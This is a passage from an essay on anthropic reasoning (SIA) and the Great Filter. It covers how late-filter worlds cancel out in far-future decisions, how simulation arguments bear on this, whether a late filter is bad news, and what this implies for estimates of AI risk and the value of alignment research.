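SIA gives more weight to worlds where civilizations like ours usually fail, but each civilization in those worlds is less likely to use its resources. To find how much of the expected far future lies in each world, we multiply its probability by q\*:

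(P(q\*)/q\*) × q\* = P(q\*).

In the example, 0.9% × 0.5, 9% × 0.05 and 90% × 0.005 all come to about 0.45%. Each world therefore accounts for a third of the resources we can expect to use, which matches the equal odds we began with. When we choose between plans for the far future, we should weight the three worlds equally, as we would have without Grace's argument.

A late filter changes how many civilizations reach our stage more than it changes how much of the universe they end up with. Ten thousand civilizations with a 1% chance of expanding produce about 100 expanding civilizations, and so do 200 civilizations with a 50% chance. Finnveden concluded from this that someone who holds the total view and thinks most value lies in the far future should set priorities mainly by their original estimates of each scenario. Anthropic decision theory leads to the same conclusion.

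The cancellation is exact if our work improves what we do with the galaxies, or raises our chance of success by the same proportion in every world. If the work instead adds one percentage point to that chance in every world, the cancellation is not exact, because 90% of the expected benefit comes from the world where q\* is 0.005. But in that world an extra percentage point would triple a civilization's chance of success, and Shulman's argument is a good reason to doubt that we have found a way to do that. If all our copies tripled their chances at once, they would also compete with each other for some of the same galaxies.

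In the Center on Long-Term Risk report, the universe that best fits our observations differs sharply from the one that someone on the total view has especially strong reason to act on. About 2.5% of civilizations like ours go on to expand in the first, compared with about 90% in the second. These are single examples from the model, not averages, but the same person could expect to live in the first universe and still plan for the second.

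### When they don't cancel out

People who care only about those alive today shouldn't multiply by q\*, because they don't care whether anyone ever uses the galaxies. If they accept SIA, they should still assign a 90% probability to a severe filter, which gives them more reason to worry about any part of it that could kill people soon. A filter that strikes in 10,000 years, or that only stops a happy civilization from spreading through space, gives them no reason to worry.

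Someone who wants to know what will happen to us shouldn't multiply by q\* either. If SIA is the right rule for forming beliefs, we have about a 1.4% chance of expanding in the example. Multiplying by q\* shows where our choices matter most, but it doesn't make us more likely to survive.

On the average view, a thousand civilizations making the same choice don't automatically matter more than one, so there is no extra weight on late filters for q\* to cancel. Suppose we are the only civilization that will ever exist. Multiplying the original odds by q\* then puts 90% of the weight on the world where q\* is 0.5, 9% on the middle one and 1% on the worst, so someone on the average view should act as if our chances are good. (If the universe is big enough to contain many copies of us, some will get through however low q\* is, and the three worlds get roughly equal weight again.)

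### What simulations do to the argument

Grace's argument assumes that everyone who sees what we see lives on a planet that reached our stage naturally. Xu and Shulman point out that a civilization that controls whole galaxies might simulate enormous numbers of earlier civilizations. If each of its galaxies held a trillion times as many simulated people in our apparent situation as a galaxy full of doomed civilizations would hold real ones, SIA would favour the universe with simulations by a trillion to one.

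A universe with that many simulations needs civilizations that expand and use most of its resources. Xu and Shulman therefore argue that if we apply SIA consistently, we should conclude that we are probably in a simulation and that we have no strong reason to think real civilizations face a late filter. They endorse neither conclusion, because they prefer an approach closer to anthropic decision theory. But they argue that people who accept SIA's extreme conclusion about the filter have no good reason to reject its extreme conclusion about simulations.

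In the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk report, Tristan Cook agreed that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations. Another participant replied that it still implies doom for us. If we are in a simulation, it will probably be a short one, since simulating a few centuries on one planet takes much less computation than simulating the settlement of galaxies. If we aren't in one, SIA again favours a universe with many real civilizations at our stage, most of which fail.

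The reply seems right, and it limits how much simulations matter for decisions about the far future. People in a short simulation can't affect real galaxies, so anyone who cares mainly about those galaxies should concentrate on the possibility that we aren't simulated. Grace's argument applies in that case, but so does the cancellation. Simulations matter more for forecasting, because they change what "doom" would mean. Cook distinguished between someone switching off our simulation and an AI destroying the real Earth.

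### Whether a late filter is bad news at all

Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped probes would find Mars lifeless, because traces of life there would suggest that more of the filter is ahead of us. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* disputes this reasoning with a thought experiment. A powerful being will toss a coin and destroy humanity if it lands heads, and we can choose whether the toss happens in one minute or in five years. We should choose five years, since the odds are the same and everyone lives longer. The post argues that it is inconsistent to prefer a late filter when we have the choice and then treat evidence of one as bad news.

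The post is right that a universe with a late filter contains more life. Suppose a single civilization reaches our stage in one universe and is certain to expand, while in another, 1,000 reach our stage and one expands. One civilization expands in each universe, but the second universe also has 999 others that lived for a while. Someone choosing from outside might well prefer the second.

We aren't choosing from outside, though. Hanson replied that for people who know they have already passed the earlier filters, learning that the biggest ones lie ahead is "surely discouraging, if useful". Another commenter preferred an early coin toss that we know we have won to a late one we might still lose. The post's author then admitted not really knowing what makes news good or bad, and said the claim might be wrong.

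Hanson and the commenter seem to have the stronger argument. In the example, a civilization at our stage is certain to expand in the first universe and has a one in a thousand chance in the second, so its members have good reason to hope they are in the first. The disagreement also makes little practical difference. According to the post, spending heavily to prevent late filters would waste resources in universes without one, but can be justified because universes with one contain more copies of us. For the far future, each copy's lower chance of getting through offsets their greater number. The greater number still counts in full if the aim is to save the people alive at our stage.

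### What this means for AI

SIA doesn't show which danger makes up the filter, but Olson and Ord's formula lowers our estimated chance of getting past a danger most where we are least certain of that chance. Suppose we think our chance of surviving future pandemics is either 90% or 95%, and our chance of getting past AI without it ending all expansion from Earth is either 5% or 50%. If we start by treating the two values in each pair as equally likely, our overall chance for pandemics barely changes from 92.5%, while our chance for AI falls from 27.5% to about 9%, mainly because we knew less about AI to begin with.

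But expansion by a misaligned AI counts as success in q\*, so SIA raises the probability only of AI disasters that leave nothing to expand. For this reason, a commenter on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* thought SIA should make AI less of a concern relative to other existential risks.

Suppose that any expansion from Earth has a 50% chance of being misaligned, however likely expansion is. Applying SIA to the three values of q\* then lowers the chance of misaligned expansion from about 9% to 0.7%, and lowers the chance of aligned expansion by the same amount. The chance that an expanding AI is aligned stays at 50%, so Grace's argument gives us no reason to think alignment is harder than we thought.

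It also gives us no reason to think alignment research is futile. Shulman's argument limits how often any common plan can get a civilization through a late filter, but not how often alignment research can make an expanding AI aligned, because civilizations whose misaligned AIs expanded got through the filter too.
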